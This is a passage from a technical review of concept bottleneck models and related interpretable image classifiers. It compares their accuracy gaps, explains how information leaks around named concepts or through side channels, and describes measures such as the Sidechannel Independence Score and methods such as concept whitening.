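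The concept predictor is already trained when distillation begins, so the gain comes from improving the weights that the final step, f, puts on the concepts. The remaining gap of 5.8 points on ImageNet100 and 11.9 on Places365 could reflect missing concepts, wrongly scored ones, or the limits of a linear final step. Tapli and colleagues do not separate these causes, and they say that distilled models still need to be checked for information hidden in the concept scores.

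The gap also depends on which vision-language model supplies the target scores for the concepts. The results above use SAIL. With SigLIP instead, the distilled model on the same ResNet-50 features reached 90.1%, 1.2 points below the probe. For a newer image network, Perception Encoder, the gap was 0.4 points with SigLIP and 3.0 with SAIL.

These smaller gaps are hard to interpret. To test whether a concept list suits a dataset, Tapli and colleagues measure how strongly an image's scores concentrate on a few concepts. With SAIL, the scores were clearly more concentrated for relevant concepts than for terms from Roman law. With SigLIP and the two other scoring models, concentration hardly differed between the two lists on ImageNet100. SAIL, the only model whose scores clearly reflected the concepts' relevance, gave the lowest accuracy with all four image networks.

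### Concepts taken from the network

De Santis and colleagues suspected that many concepts proposed by a language model are useless for the task or impossible to learn from the images. The lists for skin lesions, for example, included "warm to the touch". The team's alternative, the mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM), starts from what the network has already learned, using a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, names a feature by comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that do not. It then labels up to 1,000 images as showing the named concept or not. A new concept layer learns from these labels, so its scores reflect how GPT-4.1 applies the name, which may not match the original feature. Finally, the team trains a sparse linear layer as the last step.

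At five concepts per decision, M-CBM scored 73.7% on the birds and 72.2% on ImageNet, with gaps of 3.0 and 4.0 points. On ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion images in seven categories, the gap was 6.6 points. Averaged over targets from 5 to 30 concepts per decision, the gaps were 2.5 points on birds, 2.5 on ImageNet and 3.9 on skin lesions. A tighter constraint, which limits each class to an average of five nonzero weights instead of counting contributions, raised the gaps to 4.1, 4.9 and 10.0 points. Because the skin-lesion set has only seven classes, this limit allows at most 35 concepts in total, too few to cover the variety within a class.

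These results depend heavily on the model that does the labelling. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with an openly available model, accuracy on ImageNet at five concepts per decision fell from 72.2% to 56.8%, though on the birds it fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. The open model gave many features similar, generic names, so they merged into fewer concepts. GPT-4.1 is not very reliable either. It agreed with the crowdworkers' bird labels about 69% of the time, although those labels are themselves noisy. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of 25 raised the agreement to 74%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from about $370 to about $9,250.

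*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a sparse autoencoder, with 8,192 features, but keeps only those that a particular task requires. The teacher is a small neural network trained on the same image features, which come from a network whose weights are fixed. The method adds concepts one at a time. It fits the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and finds the images where the fit is worst. In those images, it looks for regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, then adds the feature active there that best explains the remaining error. An automated agent names the concepts only after the selection is complete.

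On four of six image datasets, AnyBottle came within 0.3 points of its teacher or surpassed it. It fell 1.8 points short on Dogs-10, a set of ten similar breeds, and 2.2 points short on the skin lesion dataset, a gap the paper describes as within two points. It needed 34 to 110 concepts for the general subsets of ImageNet, 166 for the dataset of 102 kinds of flower, and 447 for the skin lesions.

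The gaps are small partly because one of the procedure's conditions for stopping is that the bottleneck has caught up with the teacher on held-out validation images. Harder tasks therefore use more concepts and lose less accuracy than they otherwise would. The small gaps also depend on first adapting the autoencoder to the task. With an autoencoder trained only on general web images, the gap on skin lesions was 12.4 points. When Stammer and colleagues restricted each concept to "present" or "absent", the average gap over the six datasets rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the gap on skin lesions rose from 2.2 to 4.6. Most of the bottlenecks also needed more concepts.

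AnyBottle is also a weaker test of human concepts than M-CBM because it does not train the scores to agree with the names. A wrong name therefore does not lower accuracy. For example, the agent named one feature after a fuel nozzle, although several images that activate it show chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts.

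### Which gaps are comparable

In the table, a positive gap means the unconstrained model is more accurate. Stammer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, regardless of how many images it has.

| Model and constraint | Dataset | Concepts | Source of concepts | Baseline | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint, λ = 0.01 | CUB birds | 112 | Bird attributes labelled by crowdworkers | Same network, no concept loss | 2.4 |
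| Koh, sequential | CUB birds | 112 | As above | As above | 6.8 |
| Koh, joint, λ = 1 | Knee x-rays | 10 | Radiologists | As above | RMSE lower by 0.023 |
| Label-free, five concepts per decision, run by De Santis and colleagues | CUB birds | 208 | Language model | Network that supplies the features | 18.6 |
| Label-free, as above | ImageNet | 4,523 | Language model | As above | 14.0 |
| M-CBM, five concepts per decision | CUB birds | 278 | Network's features, named by GPT-4.1 | As above | 3.0 |
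| M-CBM, as above | Skin lesions | 73 | As above | As above | 6.6 (balanced: 5.2) |
| M-CBM, as above | ImageNet | 2,648 | As above | As above | 4.0 |
| Tapli and colleagues, non-linear | ImageNet100 | 4,751 | Language model | Linear probe on the same features | 9.0 |
| Tapli, non-linear, distilled | ImageNet100 | 4,751 | Language model | As above | 5.8 |
| Tapli, non-linear | Places365 | Not given | Language model | As above | 13.7 |
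| Tapli, non-linear, distilled | Places365 | Not given | Language model | As above | 11.9 |
| AnyBottle, by Stammer and colleagues | Imagenette (10 classes) | 34 | Features chosen to match a teacher | Small network on the same backbone | −0.3 |
| AnyBottle | Dogs-10 | 37 | As above | As above | 1.8 |
| AnyBottle | Machines-15 | 110 | As above | As above | −0.3 |
| AnyBottle | Mixed-20 | 76 | As above | As above | 0.3 |
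| AnyBottle | Flowers-102 | 166 | As above | As above | −1.1 |
| AnyBottle | Skin lesions | 447 | As above | As above | 2.2 |

Each row compares two models that use the same image network and images, so the gap is mostly due to the constraint. The rows from De Santis and colleagues and from Tapli and colleagues give the cleanest comparisons among the newer results, because both models start from identical features. In the rows from Koh and colleagues, the bottleneck model was also trained on concept labels, which the standard network was not.

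The comparison between AnyBottle and its teacher is not entirely even, because the two receive different inputs. The teacher receives the average of the features over all parts of an image, while the bottleneck receives each concept's strongest activation anywhere in it. A small detail that the averaging dilutes can still reach the bottleneck, which may help explain why AnyBottle was more accurate than its teacher on flowers. Stammer and colleagues state that AI agents wrote code for the method and its competitors, and that not all of it was systematically tested.

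Comparisons between rows are much weaker evidence. On the same bird dataset, the standard network of Koh and colleagues was right 82.5% of the time and that of De Santis and colleagues 76.7%, so Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck, at 80.1%, scored higher than De Santis and colleagues' unconstrained network. Rankings of published bottlenecks have the same problem. Tapli and colleagues list their best model at 81.6% on ImageNet and the label-free bottleneck at 72.0%, but their model uses the much stronger Perception Encoder, and they copied the label-free figure from its original paper. De Santis and colleagues include a bottleneck that works only with CLIP, and its low scores partly reflect how well CLIP suits each dataset.

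The three 2026 methods also constrain less of the network than the original method did. They add concepts on top of an ordinarily trained image network and leave that network unchanged, so their gaps measure how much accuracy drops when an answer is read from a finished network through concepts. In the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues, the concept loss also changed the image network's weights.

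## Information that gets around the named concepts

A bottleneck can lose little accuracy because its concepts carry the information the task needs. But its concept scores may also carry information that their names don't cover, or its designers may have added a second path to the output that bypasses the concepts. In either of those cases, a small accuracy gap is not evidence that human concepts were enough.

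### How one score can encode a species

Suppose P and Q are two equally common sparrows, and both have striped wings. The correct value of "striped wing" is "yes" in every photograph, so a model that uses only the true concept names the right species half the time. But Q's stripes are fainter, and the network's score for "striped wing" averages 0.71 for P and 0.63 for Q, with a standard deviation of 0.04 within each species. If the scores for each species follow a bell curve, a final step that answers P whenever the score exceeds 0.67 is right 84% of the time. If four concepts each show the same difference and spread, and their scores vary independently within each species, averaging the scores raises the accuracy to 97.7%.

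Mutual information reveals the problem, but concept accuracy misses it because almost every score is above 0.5 and rounds to the correct "yes". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), meaning that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. Telling the sparrows apart takes one bit of information. The true concept supplies none of it, while the score, split at a threshold of 0.67, supplies about 0.37 bits. The paper also describes inter-concept leakage, in which the score for one concept carries extra information about another.

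Joint training can widen the difference. If it moves P's average score to 0.80 and Q's to 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 tells P from Q correctly 99.4% of the time, and nearly all the scores still round to "yes". Lowering Q's score adds about 0.05 nats to its concept loss. At λ = 0.01, the setting Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0005 to the total loss, so the concept loss does little to prevent the change.

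Leakage can also make interventions reduce accuracy. Suppose a birder sees a score of 0.63, knows that the wing is striped, and corrects the score to 1. The final step then answers P. If she corrects the score for every photograph this way, the model always answers P, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 50% even though all her corrections were true. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that, in general, an intervention supplies only the concept's intended meaning and so overwrites any other information the score carried. The jointly trained x-ray model fits this pattern, since it became slightly less accurate when Koh and colleagues gave it the true concepts.

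### Irrelevant and random concepts

One way to detect leakage is to give a model too few concepts for its task and check whether its accuracy drops as far as it should. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a separate knee x-ray bottleneck model for each of the ten signs of arthritis, with that sign as its only concept. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the radiologists' true value for that sign.

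The oracles' errors (RMSE, on the scale from 0 to 3) ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the sign. The jointly trained bottlenecks, at λ = 1, had errors from 0.44 to 0.50, all lower than the best oracle's. With the tenth sign alone, the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. Adding the other nine signs only reduced the joint model's error to 0.42, so its single score evidently contained most of the network's information about the grade.

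Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training. They judged sequential bottlenecks, which learn their concepts before being trained on the task, about as accurate as the oracles. Their figures are less reassuring, because the sequential models had lower errors than the oracles for nine of the ten signs, by up to 0.09, while the standard deviations across training runs were below 0.01.

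Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training lets information get around the named concepts. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and the correct concept labels could not give more than 50% accuracy. The sequential bottleneck reached 69%.

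This happens because the probability a classifier assigns to "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance differs between, say, a nine and a zero. The probabilities for the two absent digits closely tracked the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The final step could therefore recover much of the answer from these two probabilities, even though neither digit appeared in the images.

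Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, to rule out the possibility that fours and fives are informative simply because they are digits. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as whether an image lay on a given side of one plane. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from graded scores |
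|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar unconstrained network working directly from the pixels scored 99%, only about seven points higher than the bottleneck with graded scores for a hundred meaningless concepts. Published bottlenecks for ImageNet have thousands of concepts.

Leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task with three concepts, the true concept values predicted the answer 74.5% of the time. A bottleneck reached 95.9% when its scores could take any value, and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. An unconstrained network reached 99.3%. Predictions from the true values were therefore almost 25 points less accurate than the unconstrained network, but the better bottleneck was only 3.4 points less accurate, which could make the three concepts appear to nearly determine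 the answer.

Giving a model an extra, unlabelled neuron for missing information does not always keep that information out of the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a task with three independent yes/no facts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them hold. They named two of the facts and left an unlabelled neuron free for the third. The neuron did not reliably learn the third fact, and the scores for the two named facts still carried information about it.

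Another remedy is rounding each concept to yes or no before the final step. This would completely stop the leak in the sparrow model. It also lowers accuracy somewhat, as it did for the AnyBottle models of Stammer and colleagues. Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but a hundred concepts can still carry a hundred bits, which is why using the true values of random concepts still gave 78% in the table.

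Researchers can't always detect leakage from accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts. This measure works only when the concept list is incomplete. On the standard bird dataset, Parisini and colleagues found that the true values of all 112 attributes always identify the species. No model can exceed 100% accuracy, so the measured leakage is zero even if the model's concept scores carry extra information.

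### Random words and limits on the number of concepts

Bottlenecks that get their concepts from language models usually have no true concept values to compare with, but researchers can test them by replacing the concept names with nonsense. De Santis and colleagues did this on the bird dataset with phrases such as "bird pizza". They had the usual labelling model mark which photographs showed each phrase, then trained the bottleneck as before. Accuracy should fall sharply if the names matter.

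They first tested the method from *VLG-CBM* (2024), which uses an object detector to label concepts that a language model has proposed. Given random phrases as concepts, it came close to the unconstrained network's accuracy while relying on only one or two concepts per decision. This happened because the method saves computing by looking for each concept only in images of the classes it is assigned to. If "bird pizza" is assigned to only one species, the detector never marks it on any other, so learning to spot "bird pizza" is nearly the same as learning to spot the species.

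When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every concept on every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random concept names. Real names then did slightly better than random ones, but only when each decision used few concepts. Their own method, M-CBM, did clearly better with real names at three to five concepts per decision, but real names had little advantage from about ten concepts upward.

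Random concept names work better when there are many of them because the final step can then undo the concept layer. Tapli and colleagues described this weakness in linear bottlenecks. *VLG-CBM* shows that it can happen even with an untrained concept layer. De Santis and colleagues add that in practice about half as many concepts as features can be enough for this to happen.

Undoing the concept layer requires each class to draw on a great many concepts, so limiting that number prevents this. *VLG-CBM* introduced a limit on the average number of nonzero weights per class, which De Santis and colleagues generalised into their limit on concepts per decision. In the sparrow example, a final step that can use only one of the four scores is right 84% of the time instead of 97.7%. But a limit does not help when a single concept already encodes the class, as "bird pizza" did.

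How much accuracy a model loses when each decision can use only a few concepts depends on the quality of the concepts. On birds, label-free bottlenecks limited to five concepts per decision scored 13.0 points below their average over limits from 5 to 30, while M-CBM scored only 0.5 points below its own average. The VLG-CBM variant that checks every image lost 3.1 points on birds and 8.1 on skin lesions.

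Some of this lost accuracy was leakage and some was legitimate, since a richer description of a bird is also more accurate. The random-word control helps to separate the two by comparing accuracy with real and random names at the same limit, and the difference shows how much the real names contribute. The control also casts doubt on accuracy figures that average over loose limits, such as M-CBM's average gap of 2.5 points on birds, which includes limits at which random phrases did about as well.

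Even at five concepts per decision, some leakage probably remains. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks trained on random words still score far above chance. With the openly available labelling model, M-CBM lost little accuracy on the birds but became much worse at predicting its own concepts. Its average ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%, fell from 90% to 74%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that telling 200 birds apart takes less information than telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart, so less has to leak to make up for poor concepts.

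### Side channels added on purpose

Some designers accept that no concept list will be complete and build a side channel, a deliberate path for information the listed concepts miss. The simplest version adds unlabelled neurons next to the named concepts. In the language model Steerling-8B, the side channel is a leftover term from the concept module that also reaches the output.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, attached the extra capacity to the concepts themselves. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. A small scoring function reads both and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in proportion:

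ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The model joins the mixed vectors for all the concepts into one list, and a linear final step computes the answer from it. With 28 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, a size used in one of the bird experiments, the final step receives 448 numbers instead of 28.

To correct a concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0. If the model gave "striped wing" a probability of 0.1 but the wing is striped, the correction replaces a mixture of 10% c⁺ and 90% c⁻ with pure c⁺. To make the model respond well to corrections, the team also made corrections during training, replacing each p with its true value a quarter of the time.

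The vectors depend on the image, so c⁺ for "striped wing" is different for every bird and can hold far more than the fact that the wing is striped. This lets the model stay accurate when its concept list is short. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used fewer of the bird attributes in training, an ordinary bottleneck lost much more accuracy than concept embedding models did. Their celebrity photograph task had 256 classes but only six yes/no concepts, whose true values have just 64 combinations and so cannot separate all the classes. The concept embedding model was still about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

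A model that keeps its accuracy without most of its concepts must be getting the information from somewhere else, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present these results as an escape from the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Two of their other findings show that the concept vectors carry extra information. In the vectors for "has white wings", photographs of the same species lie close together, so the vectors encode the species as well as the wing colour. And after the model was trained on only 28 attributes, a simple linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. The team interprets this as a sign of meaningful representations, but it also looks like inter-concept leakage. Some of it is legitimate, because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so much about the other 84 can be inferred from the true values of the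 28.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the richer vectors tend to amplify leakage and may make these models less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage as how much more information each predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does, averaged over concepts. In a single training run per design, the concept embedding model scored 0.098 and the ordinary bottleneck 0.052. An energy-based design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts.

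### What interventions reveal

Interventions are a more direct test of whether a model uses its concepts, because they change only the concepts. If a model depends on them, true corrections should raise its accuracy and false ones should lower it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried both kinds of correction on models with extra unlabelled neurons. These models were accurate before any intervention, but correcting their concepts had little effect, and ordinary bottlenecks became more accurate than them once several concepts were set to their true values. Setting concepts to wrong values also did little to reduce their accuracy, because they relied mostly on the extra neurons rather than the concept scores they displayed.

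True corrections strongly raised the accuracy of concept embedding models, which outperformed ordinary bottlenecks on the celebrity photographs when experts set a large share of the concepts. Much of this came from the corrections made during training. The effect of false corrections is harder to interpret. A few of them did little damage to concept embedding models but quickly hurt ordinary bottlenecks. The team counts this as protection against human mistakes, and suggests that the vector for the wrong state still carries useful information about the answer. If so, a person who switches "striped wing" off and sees no change in the answer cannot conclude that stripes were irrelevant, because the model may still be predicting the species from the "not striped" vector.

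A model that responds well when its concepts are corrected may rely heavily on them, but it could rely just as heavily on the side channel.

### Measuring reliance on a side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, by David Debot and Giuseppe Marra, offers a measure of this dependence. They describe all such models with three functions. Two of them take the input and compute concepts c and side information z, respectively, and the third computes the answer from c and z. To cut the side channel, they replace z with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so the model has to answer from its concepts alone.

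The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose answer stays the same when the side channel is cut. If the answer changes for 400 of 1,000 test images, the SIS is 60%. The true score lies within about 4.3 points of this figure with 95% probability, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

The SIS measures whether a model uses its side channel, not how much new information the side channel holds. Suppose the concepts fully determine the answer, but the final step gives them all zero weight and copies the answer from a single side-channel neuron. The neuron adds no information beyond the concepts, so a test of concept completeness gives a perfect result. The SIS is still low because the model doesn't use its concepts.

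The score also has limitations. If 75% of the faces in a dataset are young, a model that always answers "young" once its side channel is cut can have an SIS of about 75% without using any concept. The SIS also doesn't detect leakage inside the concept scores, since those stay in place when the side channel is cut. Debot and Marra avoid this second problem by rounding every concept to yes or no. For a model with graded scores, an SIS of 100% would be weak evidence that no information gets around the named concepts.

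Debot and Marra also use the measure as a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. The penalty is a weight β times the difference between the probabilities the model gives with and without its side channel. At β = 0, the model can use the side channel freely. As β grows, training pushes the model toward answers it can reach from its concepts alone. They tried values of β up to 5, which gives a curve of accuracy against SIS for each design.

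Without the penalty, the most accurate version of each design had a low SIS, even where the side channel was unnecessary. In one task, the model has to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the identities of the digits. Models whose final step was a neural network could have computed the sum from the concepts, but after ordinary training they still depended on the side channel. With the penalty, they reached high accuracy and hardly used the side channel.

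The tradeoff was worse for models with a linear final step on the same task. They were either very accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A weighted sum of the digit concepts can't pick out the right total, so the side channel had to supply combinations of concepts that the final step couldn't form. Making the final step simple enough for people to read may therefore shift essential computation into the side channel, which nobody can read.

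The curve was gentler for photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are facial attributes such as grey hair and the tasks include judging whether someone is young. For a model with a linear final step, the most accurate version trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, against 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons in the unpenalised model, but to named attributes such as grey hair in the penalised one. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model that relies on a side channel far more than accuracy requires. But the penalty only reduced this reliance, and the loss of 0.19 points is for the most favourable point on the curve. These concepts are incomplete, and accuracy falls further at higher values of the SIS.

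The penalty also made the models respond better to corrections. Two earlier techniques, one of which randomly switches off the side channel during training, raised the SIS less than the penalty did.

### What a user can conclude

A model that relies only partly on its concepts can still be useful. In many fields, nobody has a complete list of concepts, so the alternatives are a strict bottleneck that makes more mistakes or an unconstrained model with no concepts to correct. Leakage can also help experts improve the list. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that when graded scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values, the concepts are probably irrelevant or too coarse.

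A side channel is even more useful if the user can switch it off. Suppose a model with an SIS of 80% grades a knee x-ray as severe. A radiologist can run the model again without the side channel. If the grade stays the same, as it does for four x-rays in five, the listed signs are enough to produce it. If the grade changes, the original grade depended on information outside the list, and she knows to examine that x-ray more closely.

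She still cannot conclude that the model used only the listed signs, or that nothing unwanted, such as the make of the x-ray machine, influenced the grade. Even when both runs agree, the model may have reached its answer differently in the first. She also cannot treat a concept's weight as medical evidence. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model in which the score for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. If the score leaks, one can infer little from this about how closely tremors and the disease are related.

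Asking people whether an explanation looks convincing doesn't solve this. In *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), volunteers compared explanations from three kinds of bottleneck in 900 pairings, and all three judges agreed on only 31% of the pairings. Each explanation showed the five concepts that contributed most, with their contributions rescaled to add up to one, so it would look the same whether those concepts accounted for nearly all of the decision or a small part of it.

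In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the joint bottleneck had a much smaller accuracy gap than the sequential one, but some of its extra accuracy may have come from information that its concept names don't describe. Margeloiu and colleagues compared which concepts mattered to each model's answers with which ones mattered to a predictor that used the true concept values. The match was weak for the sequential model (R² of 0.47, where 1 is perfect) and weaker for the joint one (0.24). An accuracy gap therefore means little without a measure of how much information passes outside the named concepts.

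## Concept whitening and other constraints on a hidden layer

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced concept whitening, which constrains a hidden layer, one of the layers between input and output. Axes not assigned to a concept act as a large side channel, so this constraint is much looser than a concept bottleneck.

### How concept whitening works

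A concept whitening layer replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard part of image networks that shifts and scales each neuron's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1. Chen and colleagues point out that because batch normalisation leaves the neurons correlated with one another, the activations for photographs of unrelated things can lie in almost the same direction from the origin.

Concept whitening starts by removing the correlations. Let Z be a table of activations with one row per neuron and one column per image, μ the average column, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. The layer computes

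ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ1ᵀ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones, so the average comes off every image. Afterwards each neuron has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Many matrices W meet the condition. Chen and colleagues use W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary and Λ holds the variance along each.

Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and a photograph gives them the values 1 and 0.5. Their sum varies much more across photographs than their difference, so whitening shrinks the sum and stretches the difference. The photograph's values become 1.12 and 0.

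Whitened activations stay uncorrelated under any rotation, which leaves training free to pick the rotation that suits the concepts. For each concept, someone collects example images, which can come from a different dataset. The layer then learns a matrix Q, whose columns q₁, q₂ and so on are the new axes, by maximising

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀψ(zᵢ), subject to QᵀQ = I

Here j runs over the concepts and i over the nⱼ examples of concept j. Each concept's examples should on average score as high as possible on that concept's axis, while all the axes stay at right angles. If the "bed" axis in the two-neuron example points along (0.6, 0.8), the photograph scores 0.67 for "bed" and −0.89 on the other axis, and these two scores determine the original pair exactly.

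Training alternates between the task and the concepts. Most steps are ordinary training on the task loss, with Q fixed. After every 20 batches of images, one step updates Q and leaves all the other weights alone. An ordinary gradient step would spoil the right angles, so Chen and colleagues use the Cayley transform:

Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient of the concept objective, with its sign reversed for minimising, and η is the step size. Because Aᵀ = −A, the matrix in front of Q preserves lengths and angles, so the axes stay perpendicular. In a convolutional network, each "neuron" here is a channel, that is, a map of activations across the image, and the layer reduces each map to a single concept score.

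### Accuracy on scenes and skin lesions

Chen and colleagues took four image networks that others had already trained on the scene dataset Places365, replaced one batch normalisation layer in each with a whitening layer, and trained them for one more pass over the data. In each run they picked three concepts at random from 80 kinds of object, such as "person" or "airplane". The table shows averages over five runs and several positions of the whitening layer. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

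| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, whitened | Gap (points) | Top-5, original | Top-5, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% | 0.3 | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% | 0.6 | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% | −0.2 | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% | −0.2 | 85.2% | 85.6% |

The accuracy gaps are small in both directions. The whitened networks were trained for one more pass over the data than the originals, which could explain the two slight gains and could also hide a slight loss. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues also saw no significant slowdown in training.

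The accuracy loss varied with depth in some networks. ResNet18 lost about half a point when the whitening layer sat between the 4th and 10th layers, and a full point at the 16th. ResNet50 was also slightly less accurate with the layer in its later positions, but VGG16 and DenseNet161 showed no such pattern. The concept names fit worst in the early positions. At the 2nd layer of ResNet18, the "bed" axis ranked images of beds above other images with a ROC-AUC of 69%, compared with 91% at the 16th. After only two layers of computation, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background.

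The method does separate concepts in the late layers. Chen and colleagues divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet18 and 0.35 with whitening. It was 0.85 in a third network that had an extra loss for classifying the concepts but no whitening, so training a layer to recognise concepts did little to give them separate directions.

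The skin-lesion study used 9,058 images to test how well networks could tell malignant lesions from benign ones. A standard ResNet18 reached a balanced accuracy of 71.65%, and the whitened version reached 72.26%, averaged over the positions tried for the whitening layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening helped as a regulariser, because many neurons in the standard network were almost perfectly correlated. But the test set held only about 1,800 images, so chance alone could shift either figure by around a point. The result is therefore stronger evidence that whitening did not greatly reduce accuracy than that it improved it.

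### Why the gap is small, and what later layers may do

The concept examples change only the rotation matrix Q, and every other weight trains on the task loss alone. In a joint bottleneck, by contrast, the concept loss also changes the image network's weights. Concept whitening therefore sets the axes along which the network's features are read, but does little to change the features themselves.

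The layer also discards no information. Multiplying by Q undoes the rotation, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening (provided no neuron is an exact combination of the others), so the limit on information in strict bottlenecks does not apply. However, the non-linear function that normally follows such a layer typically sets negative values to zero, and rotating the axes changes which values are negative. Later weights then have to adjust, which is probably one reason the network needs further training.

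Most of the axes are also not assigned to any concept. In the 16th layer of ResNet18, only three of the 512 axes were. Three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most eight groups of scenes, so with 365 equally common categories they would allow an accuracy of at most about 2%. The network scored 54%, so nearly all of its accuracy must depend on something other than the plain meaning of the three concepts.

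Forcing every axis to be uncorrelated would be more restrictive with many named concepts, especially related ones. For example, airplanes usually appear with sky. An experiment with nine concepts on 512 axes hardly tests this limit. Chen and colleagues concede that the constraint may be too strong for some tasks, and they propose grouping related concepts into blocks, with correlations allowed inside a block.

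Concept whitening doesn't force later layers to use a named axis. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do by shuffling one axis's values among the test images and dividing the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio near 1 means that the network doesn't rely on the axis. Shuffling "airplane" raised the loss for the category "airfield" and made almost no difference for "bedroom". For the skin lesions, they had named two concepts, "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across". The age axis had a ratio of about 1. The size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the axes, but the most important axis had no name. Judging by the images that activated it, this axis seemed to track the lesion's border, and doctors treat an irregular border as a warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist could learn from that finding but could not have corrected how the model assessed borders,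 because nobody had labelled them.

Shuffling can also miss information about a concept that is stored elsewhere in the layer. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. For example, if x follows a bell curve centered on zero with a variance of one, x and x² − 1 are uncorrelated even though x determines x² − 1. Another axis could carry such a function of the "bed" score, and later layers could use it. The training objective doesn't penalize this, nor does it penalize a "bed" score that also encodes something else, as in the leaking bottlenecks.

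Later researchers have adapted the layer to graph neural networks, which take in objects and the links between them. A chapter of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies it to molecules, with molecular properties as the concepts. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) does the same for a family of layered oxides. Neither work replicates the results on photographs. The accuracy figures in the table come from the inventors' own experiments.

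### Rewarding or penalising units that respond to one class

Concept whitening sets aside a few axes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, put pressure on every unit in a network's convolutional layers, where a unit is again one channel. They measured how strongly each unit favours a single class:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for zebras and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5, while a unit that responds only to zebras has an index of 1. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks on the usual task loss minus α times the average index, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

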